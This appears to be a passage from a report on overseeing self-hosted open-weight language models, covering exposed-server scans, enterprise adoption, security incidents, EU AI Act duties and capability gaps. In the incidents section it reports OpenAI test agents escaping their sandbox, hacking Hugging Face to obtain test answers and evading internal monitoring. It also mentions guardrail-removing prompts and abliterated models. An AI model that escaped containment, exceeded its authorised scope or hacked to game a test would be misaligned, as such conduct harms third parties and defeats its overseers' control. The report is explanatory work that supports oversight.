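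Most of the models were compressed. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantisations in the census, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. Compression may have changed how readily these models refuse requests, but nearly half the hosts used Q4_K_M, the format that left refusals unchanged in both of the small models Kaya tested it on.

At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, used a standard prompt that removes the model's guardrails. The true number could be higher, because SentinelLABS could read only the prompts that servers returned on request. Owners don't need such a prompt if they install an abliterated model, which has already lost most of its refusals.

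SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common model families, whichever way it counted. It warns that a flaw in one popular model or format could affect a large share of the hosts at once. The same concentration could help defenders, because a probe or fix for one popular model would work for many owners, if they heard about it and installed it. The average number of models per host rose from three in March to four by the autumn, and each model needs its own tests.

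### Do the owners know who is using their servers?

*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, by Marr, describes how the security company Intruder searched for AI software at web addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm". Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered without requiring a login. It also looked at Langflow and Flowise, two tools for building agents, and Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with self-hosted models.

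| Software | Servers found | Servers without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Open WebUI requires a login by default, while Ollama's local interface has none. There is no obvious reason why people who install Open WebUI would be 150 times as careful as people who install Ollama, so the difference probably comes mostly from the defaults.

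LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) blames Ollama's developers for shipping it without authentication and without a warning when an owner opens it to the network. LeakIX, which counted the exposed servers in February, thinks it absurd to expect ordinary users to build a separate login system. But a new installation is closed to the network until somebody opens it.

People can open an Ollama server to outside connections without realising it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, looks at the example command that Ollama's documentation gives for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated packages. The command makes Ollama reachable from outside the machine, and Docker routes the traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall. An administrator could therefore add a firewall rule to block the connection, see the rule in place and still have an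 open server.

A broader count in September 2026 gave an even worse result. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which demands credentials before the server responds. Some of the others may have a login page inside the application, so the result doesn't mean that 98% would have answered a stranger's prompt. Intruder's 31% is better evidence of how many would answer, because Intruder sent a prompt.

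Owners can hardly oversee strangers' use of a model if they don't know about it. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 read the lists of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers. According to Cornelißen, it found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, and some of the entries dated from June. An owner can display this list with one short command. On the servers with entries from June, either nobody had checked the list for about five months or nobody had recognised a strange entry.

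Some of these servers may not be running the model that people use. On 79% of them, the list included at least one "cloud" model, which runs on Ollama's machines rather than the owner's. An entry in the list doesn't prove that anyone uses the model, but Intruder found 518 models that were front ends for well-known models from companies such as Anthropic and Google. An organisation using one of these front ends may think of its assistant as self-hosted, but it can't inspect activations or freeze the weights, and its prompts go to someone else.

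### Why scans can't show how most self-hosters behave

An internet scan won't find the hospital's server if it is behind a firewall, or an Ollama installation that still has its default setting. Nobody knows how many private servers there are, so nobody can calculate what share of self-hosters are careless. The 7,675 servers Rapid7 found would be half of all Ollama servers if there were 15,350 in total, but less than 1% if there were a million.

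Scans also count things that aren't deployments. According to Censys' *Ollama Drama*, many of the apparent Ollama servers on Amazon's network are probably honeypots, decoys that attract attackers for researchers to study. More than 70% of the hosts there ran 49 or more services, which no ordinary server needs to do, while no host at the cloud company Hetzner ran more than 26. After Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services, about 10,600 exposed Ollama services remained.

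Identifying the owners is even harder. SentinelLABS placed 56% of its hosts on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home broadband. When it grouped the networks differently, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each had 32%. It couldn't classify up to 19% of hosts. Knowing the network type also doesn't identify the owner, because a small clinic and a hobbyist may use the same kind of connection, and a hobbyist and a bank may rent machines from the same cloud company.

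Even a server's answers don't show for certain who owns it. Marr thinks some servers that replied to "Hello" were clearly built to process sensitive medical data. One that offered help with anxiety and sleep problems could be a clinic's assistant or somebody's private experiment. Intruder decided it would be wrong to investigate further. It also found more than 90 exposed instances of agent-building software in sectors such as government, marketing and finance, so the problem isn't confined to hobbyists.

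### What ordinary companies have installed

Better evidence about companies comes from their cloud accounts. The Google-owned security company Wiz collected configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* reports that at least 63% of organisations self-hosted AI models and at least 90% ran some self-hosted AI software. The report's web page applies the 90% figure to models, but the report itself applies it to software. Wiz counted AI models in general, so some of the 63% may not host a language model.

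Many of these organisations didn't choose the models they host. Of the 63% that self-host a model, 68% got at least some of their models through third-party software, and 18% got them only that way. So out of every 100 organisations, about 20 installed all their models directly, about 32 have a mixture, and about 11 have only models that came with third-party software.

Suppose the hospital buys a program for searching patient records, and the program includes a small open-weight model. The weights are on the hospital's server, so the hospital is technically self-hosting. But the software company chose the model, its version and its precision, and the hospital's staff may never have seen the inference engine. They could check the files against the developer's signature or train a probe, but only if they know the model is there. In this case, the hospital loses a provider's monitoring without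 gaining much oversight of its own.

Companies often don't have a complete list of the AI services they run. In a 2025 Wiz survey, 87% of respondents said they were using AI services, and 25% couldn't see which AI services were running in their environment. The question covered rented services as well as self-hosted ones, and Wiz sells tools for finding them, so the 25% may overstate the problem for self-hosted models. But if even a tenth of companies were in this position, it would be a more basic problem than any weakness of probes, because a company can't set up logs or tests for a model it doesn't know about.

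Wiz's main figures come from configuration data, which can show that a model is installed, and perhaps which permissions it has, but not whether an employee reads a sample of the answers each morning or reruns old cases after an update. The 63% is therefore the share of organisations that have access to a model's internals, and anywhere from almost none to almost all of them could be using that access.

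### What companies want from open weights

A company's reasons for choosing an open-weight model affect how much it will spend on oversight. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons for adoption, and judges that many organisations neglect the risks.

Gillin (2026) also emphasizes cost in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes a platform for building apps, told Gillin that most work by AI agents isn't hard enough to justify the price of a frontier model, and that companies are "chartering a jet to cross the street". Open-weight models' share of traffic through one popular gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

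That rise shows how quickly developers have adopted open-weight models, but it isn't evidence of self-hosting, because a gateway such as Vercel's passes each request to a company that hosts the model. Many of its users apparently want the cheaper model without the work of running it.

Privacy and control are closer to oversight than cost is, but neither is the same as oversight. A hospital that self-hosts a model to simplify letters gets the privacy it wants if the letters stay on its own network, whether or not anyone checks the simplified versions. A bank that self-hosts for control may only want to prevent a supplier from raising the price or withdrawing the model.

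A company that self-hosts mainly to save money has an incentive to cut oversight, because oversight adds to its costs. A guard model takes up memory, a second model that reads every trace can cost as much to run as the first, and letting the model reason before it answers means paying for more tokens. A manager who has seen no failures may see each as an easy saving. A rented service usually includes the provider's filters, so its customers can't save money by leaving them out. A company that self-hosts for privacy may have money left for these checks, and it already has a reason to care where the text goes.

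### Is the software around the model in good order?

The tools a company would use to manage its models give some idea of how well it maintains those models. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Wiz tested 3,074 exposed gateways running LiteLLM and found that 294 accepted "sk-1234" as the administrator's key, an example key their owners had never replaced. Anyone who tries the key on one of these gateways can administer it, so the owner can't rely on its usage limits. In Wiz's tests, the key also gave access to the credentials for other companies' models.

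Patching is often poor too. In July 2026 Censys counted 267,915 servers that exposed AI-related software, 63% more than nine months earlier, according to Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*. Most of them ran supporting tools. The most common was n8n, which connects AI models to email, databases and other systems and stores the passwords for them. Censys could identify the version on 89% of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw:

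113,926 × 0.89 × 0.76 ≈ 77,000 servers

As Hinton notes, an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable to attack or already compromised, and some of these servers surely belong to hobbyists. But installing a new version of n8n is an ordinary software update, and an owner who doesn't do it is unlikely to retest a language model's refusals, which takes more work than running an installer.

These figures again cover only servers that face the internet. A company that keeps its gateway on a private network has probably also changed the administrator's key, so the figures for well-run companies should be better. How much better is unknown, because scans miss those companies.

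### Organisations with machine-learning staff

Companies that employ specialists use the access that open weights provide, but they don't always use the activations. Giga, for example, needed the weights to stop bits of reasoning from leaking into its assistant's replies, but it could find the leaks and test the fix by reading text.

Rakuten and Google both run probes in production. Despite its size, Rakuten relied on Goodfire's specialists. Google has teams that built both the model and the software that serves it. A hospital that handles 1,000 letters a day has neither the specialists nor the traffic to make a probe worthwhile.

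The number of published cases is a poor guide to how many organisations monitor activations. Companies tend to publish when they or their suppliers have something to sell, and a supplier has little reason to describe a probe that its customer abandoned. A bank that uses a probe to detect fraud has reason to keep quiet, because criminals who know what the probe detects can try to avoid it. A government agency may not be allowed to discuss its systems. A lack of published cases from a sector could therefore mean that its organisations don't monitor activations or just that they won't discuss it.

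A short public description of an organisation's monitoring would help other deployers even if it left out the details of the detector. The most useful facts would be which text the organisation saves, who reads the alerts, how many alerts turn out to be real, and how often staff have changed or stopped something as a result. The last is the most important for oversight, because a monitor that has never led anyone to intervene may be unnecessary, broken or ignored.

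### Why activations are easy to leave unused

Inference engines are partly responsible, since a deployer can't study activations without adding a tool such as vLLM Hook, DMI-Lib or OrigaMI. None of the three works with Ollama as it stands, so an Ollama user would first have to adapt one or switch engines. Intruder's figures suggest that few people will do this unprompted. Nearly a third of the owners of exposed Ollama servers haven't added a login, which is much easier than modifying the engine to record activations they can't interpret.

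White-box tools also have to be adapted to each new model. If a company replaces its model every few months to save money, the tools for the old model may be ready just as it switches. The typical host in the SentinelLABS census has three or four models and would need a separate probe for each.

Deployers are also short of people with the right expertise. A hospital can buy a probe from a supplier, as Rakuten did, but it still needs an employee who can tell whether the probe works well. Reading a log doesn't require that expertise, and a nurse or pharmacist will often spot a wrong dose more reliably than an engineer.

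Perhaps the best reason to leave activations alone is that text answers most of the questions that come up in daily use. The hospital's staff might ask the following in an ordinary month:

| Question | Where the answer usually is |
|---|---|
| Who sent 400 requests last night? | Login records |
| Did the assistant add a dose that wasn't in the original? | The saved letter and answer |
| Did the new engine version change the answers? | A rerun of old cases |
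| Which sentence in the letter caused the mistake? | Repeated runs with edited letters |
| Did the model behave well only because it recognised a test? | The reasoning trace, if it mentions the test; otherwise perhaps the activations |

Only the last question may require looking inside the model, and it comes up mainly when the hospital is choosing one.

Text also takes far less storage than activations. If the letter, the reasoning and the answer total 8,000 tokens, they take up about 32 kilobytes. For 1,000 letters a day, the hospital would store 32 megabytes daily, or less than 12 gigabytes a year. A small model's activations would need 268 gigabytes a day, more than 8,000 times as much.

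Even text logging isn't always automatic. Marr notes that Ollama doesn't store messages directly. That reduces the harm when a stranger finds an open server, but it also leaves the owner with nothing to consult after a complaint unless the application keeps its own record. A hospital in that position should turn on logging, and give someone time to read the logs, before it considers probes.

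## What do reported incidents show?

Incidents help check the arguments so far, because in each one somebody had to notice a problem, work out what it was and stop it. We can compare them by who noticed the problem and from what signal, whether access to the model's internals helped, whether a provider would have caught the problem, and whether self-hosting caused it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

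On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, whose hub supplies many self-hosters with their models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered the hub's public models. Such tampering would have been a concern for every hospital that had recently downloaded one.

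Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own security telemetry, the records that computers keep of logins, connections and commands. It uses language models to separate real warnings from routine activity in these records, and a combination of signals triggered the alert. The company doesn't say which models it uses or who hosts them, so the detection isn't evidence for or against self-hosting. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this one took longer.

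The investigators then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried to analyse the log with frontier models through commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker sending the same text.

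The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it doesn't say how often the model was wrong.

Self-hosting gave Hugging Face control over how it used the model and where the data went. No provider could refuse the job, and the attacker's data, including the credentials mentioned in it, stayed inside the company. A managed host that ran GLM-5.2 without filters could also have allowed the job, but the data would have left the company. The investigators used GLM-5.2 to examine their servers, but the disclosure doesn't describe how they oversaw the model itself or mention anyone reading its activations.

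In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused the hacking tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, which helps explain why it cooperated. An attacker who downloads the model gets the same cooperation. Hugging Face cautions, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in comments reported by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He said closed American models are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the customer's account. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his point about accounts matters to a hospital that rents its model, because a suspension during an attack could also shut down its discharge-letter assistant.

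Preparation might have prevented the lockout. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders after the incident. A hospital that rents its model could apply to such a programme in advance. Self-hosters have to prepare too, because the small model a hospital uses to simplify letters may not be good enough to analyse a log like this one. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure.

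### How OpenAI missed its own agents

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which at first hadn't known who was responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of models with reduced refusals when they escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute, counted about 700 agents over six days, rather than the one or two assumed in earlier accounts.

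OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who led the incident response in early July didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to an internal software server, and they removed the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

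The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert concerned unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network, where the agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had already found the break-in on its servers. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that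 Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had at least as much access to these models as any self-hoster has to a downloaded one, including the weights, the activations and the raw reasoning traces. One agent wrote in its trace, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A trace monitor should have flagged that sentence, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents rather than research tests. The traces helped later, when OpenAI searched millions of old runs for similar behaviour.

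OpenAI says its current trace monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, catching the same incident is a fairly easy test.

The company also says that the safeguards on its public service would have flagged the hacking work as unsafe. The agents ran without those safeguards, without the standing instructions of OpenAI's coding product, and without a second model to review risky actions. In this respect they resembled a newly downloaded open-weight model. In preliminary experiments, restoring the instructions and the product's surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. A self-hoster can easily write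 similar instructions, though they may work less well on another model.

### A memory leak in Ollama

On 5 May 2026, the security company Cyera published details of a flaw in the inference engine Ollama that lets anyone who can reach an unpatched server read parts of its memory without logging in (*Bleeding Llama*, 2026). The memory may hold users' prompts, the application's standing instructions, and keys to other services. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 and affects versions before 0.17.1, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). If the hospital ran its assistant on such a server, the leaked text could include discharge letters.

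Cyera's researchers found the Bleeding Llama flaw in Ollama and name no victims. A security post, *Ollama "Bleeding Llama" CVE-2026-7482*, says nobody had confirmed an attack when the post was published. But Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* warns that a working demonstration was already public.

Access to the model's internals would not help an owner detect a theft of this kind. The fault is in the engine, so the model's activations and reasoning would look normal. An owner would need records of network traffic to detect the theft. An alarm set for heavy use would probably miss it because the theft takes only a few requests.

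Cyera's estimate of about 300,000 exposed servers is a count of possible targets, and it is much higher than SentinelLABS' count. Cyera also says that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but a standard installation doesn't.

Self-hosting left each owner responsible for hearing about the Ollama fix and installing it, although it didn't create the flaw. A provider could have installed the fix for all its customers at once, though it might not have found the flaw any sooner. But a similar flaw in a provider's engine could expose many customers' prompts together.

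### A stranger's attack tool on an open server

On 12 June 2026, researchers at the security company Sysdig saw a stranger use the model on an open Ollama server to make decisions for an automated hacking tool. Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that the session lasted about eight and a half hours and that the tool returned two days later for roughly another six and a half. Every target was on a private practice network. Clark says the stranger's intention is unclear, but that using somebody else's server this way is illegal regardless.

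The tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, which let Sysdig identify it. Clark doesn't say who owned the server or how Sysdig saw its traffic. An owner who logged prompts could have read the same instructions without needing activations. But Clark points out that a server strangers can find is usually "one the owner is not watching", so its owner would notice only an open port and heavier processor use.

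A provider would have had more ways to detect the misuse, such as an account, a payment method and filters that look for this kind of work. Detection might still have taken a while, because the tool's instructions described each attack as an authorised test, and thieves have used stolen keys to hosted services for weeks. The tool also requested three commercial models by name from the server. Clark concludes that the operator had connected it to a free server instead of a paid API.

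Customers of hosted services suffer similar thefts. Sysdig began tracking them in 2024, when thieves were using stolen cloud credentials, and estimated that a victim could be billed up to $46,000 a day. A customer would at least notice a bill like that, whereas a self-hoster gets no bill for a stranger's requests and may notice only that the assistant has become slow.

This hijacking was possible because the login was missing, which is a risk of running a server. Criminals can also hold a self-hoster's files to ransom. Forlini reports that Sysdig found ransomware aimed at trained models on company networks. The hospital could probably download the original weights again, but it would need its own backup of any version it had fine-tuned.

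### Harm from a model's own behaviour

The model itself did not misbehave in either Ollama case. The only confirmed harm from a model's own behaviour in these incidents came from OpenAI's agents, which ran inside the company on closed models it had trained.

That is weak evidence that self-hosted models behave well. If the hospital's assistant invents a dose in a letter and a pharmacist catches it, the hospital may correct the letter and tell nobody outside. If a patient comes to harm, staff may record a medication error without mentioning the model. An internet scan would miss both cases, and no provider would have the text.

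### When a hosted service fails its customers

Customers of hosted services also lose data, and they may learn of it late. OpenAI said that during the July intrusion, one of its agents copied some rows from a private dataset on Hugging Face into a public one. The dataset's owner depended on Hugging Face to notice and tell them. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it was still investigating whether the agent had reached customers' data, and it promised to contact those affected.

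Hugging Face was storing data in this case rather than renting out a model, but a hospital that sends its letters to a model provider depends on that provider in the same way. If the dataset's owner had kept it only on its own servers, this break-in would not have exposed it, but the owner would have had to detect attacks on those servers without Hugging Face's monitoring.

Customers can also be left uninformed without a security breach, as when a provider changes a hosted model without notice. The most serious example is Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot AI forwarded requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers could log every answer, but they would not be able to tell from the Kimi label which model had written it.

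| Incident | Who noticed, and from what? | Did internal access help? | Would a provider have caught it? | Did self-hosting cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from security telemetry | Running GLM-5.2 locally helped the investigation; the disclosure mentions no use of activations | OpenAI, whose models did it, made the connection about a week later | No |
| The same agents on OpenAI's network | OpenAI, from an alert about credentials | Traces helped afterwards, but OpenAI wasn't monitoring them closely enough at the time | OpenAI says its public service's safeguards would have | No, but the models ran without those safeguards |
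| Ollama memory leak | Cyera, by studying the software | No | Not necessarily, but it could have patched every customer's service | It left owners responsible for the fix |
| Hijacked Ollama server | Sysdig, from the text of the requests | No, the prompts were enough | Probably, though perhaps not quickly | Yes, together with the missing login |
| Private data copied on Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI later reported the copying | No sign that it did | The host caught the break-in, but not in time to prevent the copying | No, the data was with a host |
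| Requests to Kimi forwarded to Claude | Anthropic, which received the requests | Customers had none | The provider was allegedly responsible | No, self-hosting would have prevented it |

None of these accounts describes a discovery made through activations. This supports starting with text and login records, but few deployers record activations. A problem that only activations could reveal would probably have gone unnoticed and be missing from the table.

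### Why nobody can calculate a rate

It would be useful to know whether self-hosters have more incidents than organisations that rent. The number of public reports can't settle this, because it depends on three quantities:

public reports = deployments × incident rate × share of incidents that become public

Nobody knows the real numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that 20,000 organisations self-host, 200,000 rent, and 1% of each group have an incident in a year. That makes 200 incidents among self-hosters and 2,000 among renters. If 5% of the self-hosters' incidents become public but only 0.5% of the renters' do, there will be ten reports about each group. Dividing reports by deployments would then make self-hosting look ten times as dangerous as renting, although the true rates are equal.

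Open servers are over-represented in reported incidents because researchers can find them from outside and can set up decoys to attract attackers. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes several hijackings of exposed model servers, including one in which the hijacker tried to attack a real target but was blocked by the company's sensors. A copy of the report on ThreatCluster (2026) shows that the servers were Zenity's own decoys, which attracted three hijackers between March and May 2026 who wanted a model to run attack tools or help with related work. This confirms that attackers look for open servers, but it can't show how many ordinary owners they have harmed. The companies that publish such cases also sell security products, so they have a reason to look for problems their products address.

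Providers see far more of their customers' traffic than any outside researcher, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI announced its part in the July break-in one day after making the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The agents' activity in May became known only because OpenAI investigated what happened in July, so if the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, the public might never have heard about the earlier warnings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed after its long August report.

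Failures inside a private deployment are the least likely to become public. Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a detailed technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), but a hospital has little reason to publish anything similar about a badly simplified letter. The hospital's own records are therefore a better guide to its risk than the public cases. If staff record every invented dose they catch, along with who caught it and how, the hospital can at least tell how often its assistant fails and which checks work.

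## Which deployers come out ahead, and what lies between the two options?

A record of an assistant's failures is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it, and organisations differ widely in the staff they can spare. The four deployers below are illustrations.

| Self-hosting deployer | Signals it could collect | Who would read them | What it would lose without a provider | Failure that matters most |
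|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a small IT team | Letters, answers, reasoning traces, staff logins | A pharmacist, from a daily sample; IT staff for the logins | Filters, patches and somebody to call at night | A wrong dose reaches a patient |
| Bank with a model-risk department | The same kinds of record, plus reruns of old decisions | Specialists who didn't build the tool | Warnings based on attacks on other customers | The same unfair decision, repeated for thousands of applicants |
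| Defence agency on an isolated network | All text and activations, tied to named users | Security staff and analysts with clearance | Little, because a provider couldn't monitor the network anyway | A tampered model distorts intelligence on one subject |
| Software company with machine-learning engineers | Everything, including activations | Engineers on call | Links between abusive accounts | A customer misuses the product, or an agent damages a customer's systems |

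The hospital would gain the least from running the model itself. To catch a wrong dose, the pharmacist needs the original letter and the simplified one, and the hospital can save both with a rented model. If the hospital hosted the model, round-the-clock cover alone might take its whole IT team. If a provider's privacy terms are acceptable, the hospital will probably oversee a rented model better, because the provider maintains the filters and servers while the hospital's staff concentrate on the letters.

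A bank probably comes out ahead by self-hosting a model for decisions it may have to justify years later. If a customer challenges a loan refusal after two years, the bank's model-risk department, which tests models independently of the teams that build them, can load the same model, change only the applicant's sex or postcode, and run the case again. A provider might have retired a rented model by then. The bank has much less to gain from hosting a staff chatbot.

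The defence agency can't reach a provider's service from an isolated network, so its alternative to an open-weight model is a closed one, if a provider is willing to install and maintain it inside the network. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes an analyst on such a network who asks for a summary of public reports about an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. The model has to refuse the second request with "no external filter to fall back on". However, the agency can install a guard model on the same network.

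Isolation also stops a backdoor from sending data out, but it doesn't stop one from leaving a country's troop movements out of a summary. A defence agency is more likely than a hospital to be targeted with that kind of tampering, so it has the most reason to check signatures and compare weights. Monitoring is harder in the field. Scale says it fine-tuned a small model for a US Department of War customer, and that officers can use the model without communications. If a device running such a model can't connect, nobody at headquarters can read its logs until the device returns.

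The software company can use more of what it collects than the other three. Its engineers can modify the inference engine, train probes and repair the weights, as Giga did. But if it sells its product to the public, it must find and ban abusers itself, with far less data than a large provider has. It may therefore oversee the model's behaviour better than a renter would, but its users less well.

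### Duties under the EU's AI Act

A deployer's legal duties depend mainly on what it uses the model for. The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people for jobs or loans. The bank's loan tool would count as high-risk. A tool that simplifies discharge letters probably wouldn't, but one that ranks emergency patients by urgency would. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for defence.

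The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. It did so because the standards that companies need in order to show compliance weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan tool, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

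Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", monitor the system, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control those logs. A self-hoster controls the inference engine's logs as well as its application's, so it may have to keep more than a renter.

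After a serious incident, the deployer has to inform the provider first and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. This could easily happen to a deployer whose system came from a small supplier that has since closed.

Under Article 26, financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, and they keep the system's logs with the documents that law already requires. A bank's model-risk department can therefore extend an existing process. Article 26 has no equivalent rule for hospitals.

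Smaller deployers may have trouble proving that anyone is in charge. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't evidence of oversight. A deployer needs a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened. For example, the hospital could write down that the pharmacist on duty may switch off the assistant after two wrong doses in a day.

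The postponement could also discourage updates. Under the amended law, published in the EU's EUR-Lex database, the rules apply to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, a bank will have a reason to keep an old model with known weaknesses.

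### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that adapted its letter assistant to rank emergency patients would become a provider whether it rented the model or hosted it.

Under the July amendments, the original provider then has to supply documentation, describe known failure modes and give targeted technical access for testing. But AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* also lets a provider opt out by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the provider opted out, a self-hoster would still have the weights, while a renter would have only its ordinary access.

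A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access it will give. The law exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models from this duty. It is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement with every organisation that downloads its weights.

A deployer can also become the provider of the model itself, but this takes far more work. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. If fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token, the hospital would reach the threshold at 5 trillion. At 1,000 letters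 a day and 8,000 tokens per letter, that would take

5,000,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 8,000) = 625,000 days

or about 1,700 years. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. It also acknowledges that the threshold is hard to apply if nobody knows how much computation the original took.

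The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a model whose modifications fall below the threshold. Orrick reads them as leaving the original developer responsible unless the deployer markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the deployer to tell the developer about its changes, so a developer could be responsible for a fine-tune it doesn't know about.

### Contracts and liability without a provider

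A patient harmed by a wrong dose may well bring a claim against the hospital, whoever runs the model. Self-hosting mainly affects whether the hospital can recover any of the cost, since it may have no indemnity from a provider. Cooley adds that a provider's data-processing terms can help a customer meet its duties on privacy, security and breach reporting, which a self-hoster has to meet without that help.

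The main contract left is the licence, and open-weight licences are increasingly custom-made. They can restrict commercial use, limit volume or forbid particular applications, and such a clause might prevent the defence agency from using the model at all. Some also forbid using a model's outputs to develop a competing model. The software company should check for this before it trains a monitor on those outputs and sells it. Its customers may also expect an indemnity, although it has no supplier to share the cost.

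Orrick suggests that developers write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their licences to cover modifications by customers. A reporting duty would also give the developer a list of deployers to warn when it found a fault. However, a developer that adds such terms could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models, which require a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does allow reasonable restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights.

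### How far behind are open-weight models?

A deployer that self-hosts usually accepts a less capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

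The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a defence agency that rules out Chinese models faces a lag of about six months.

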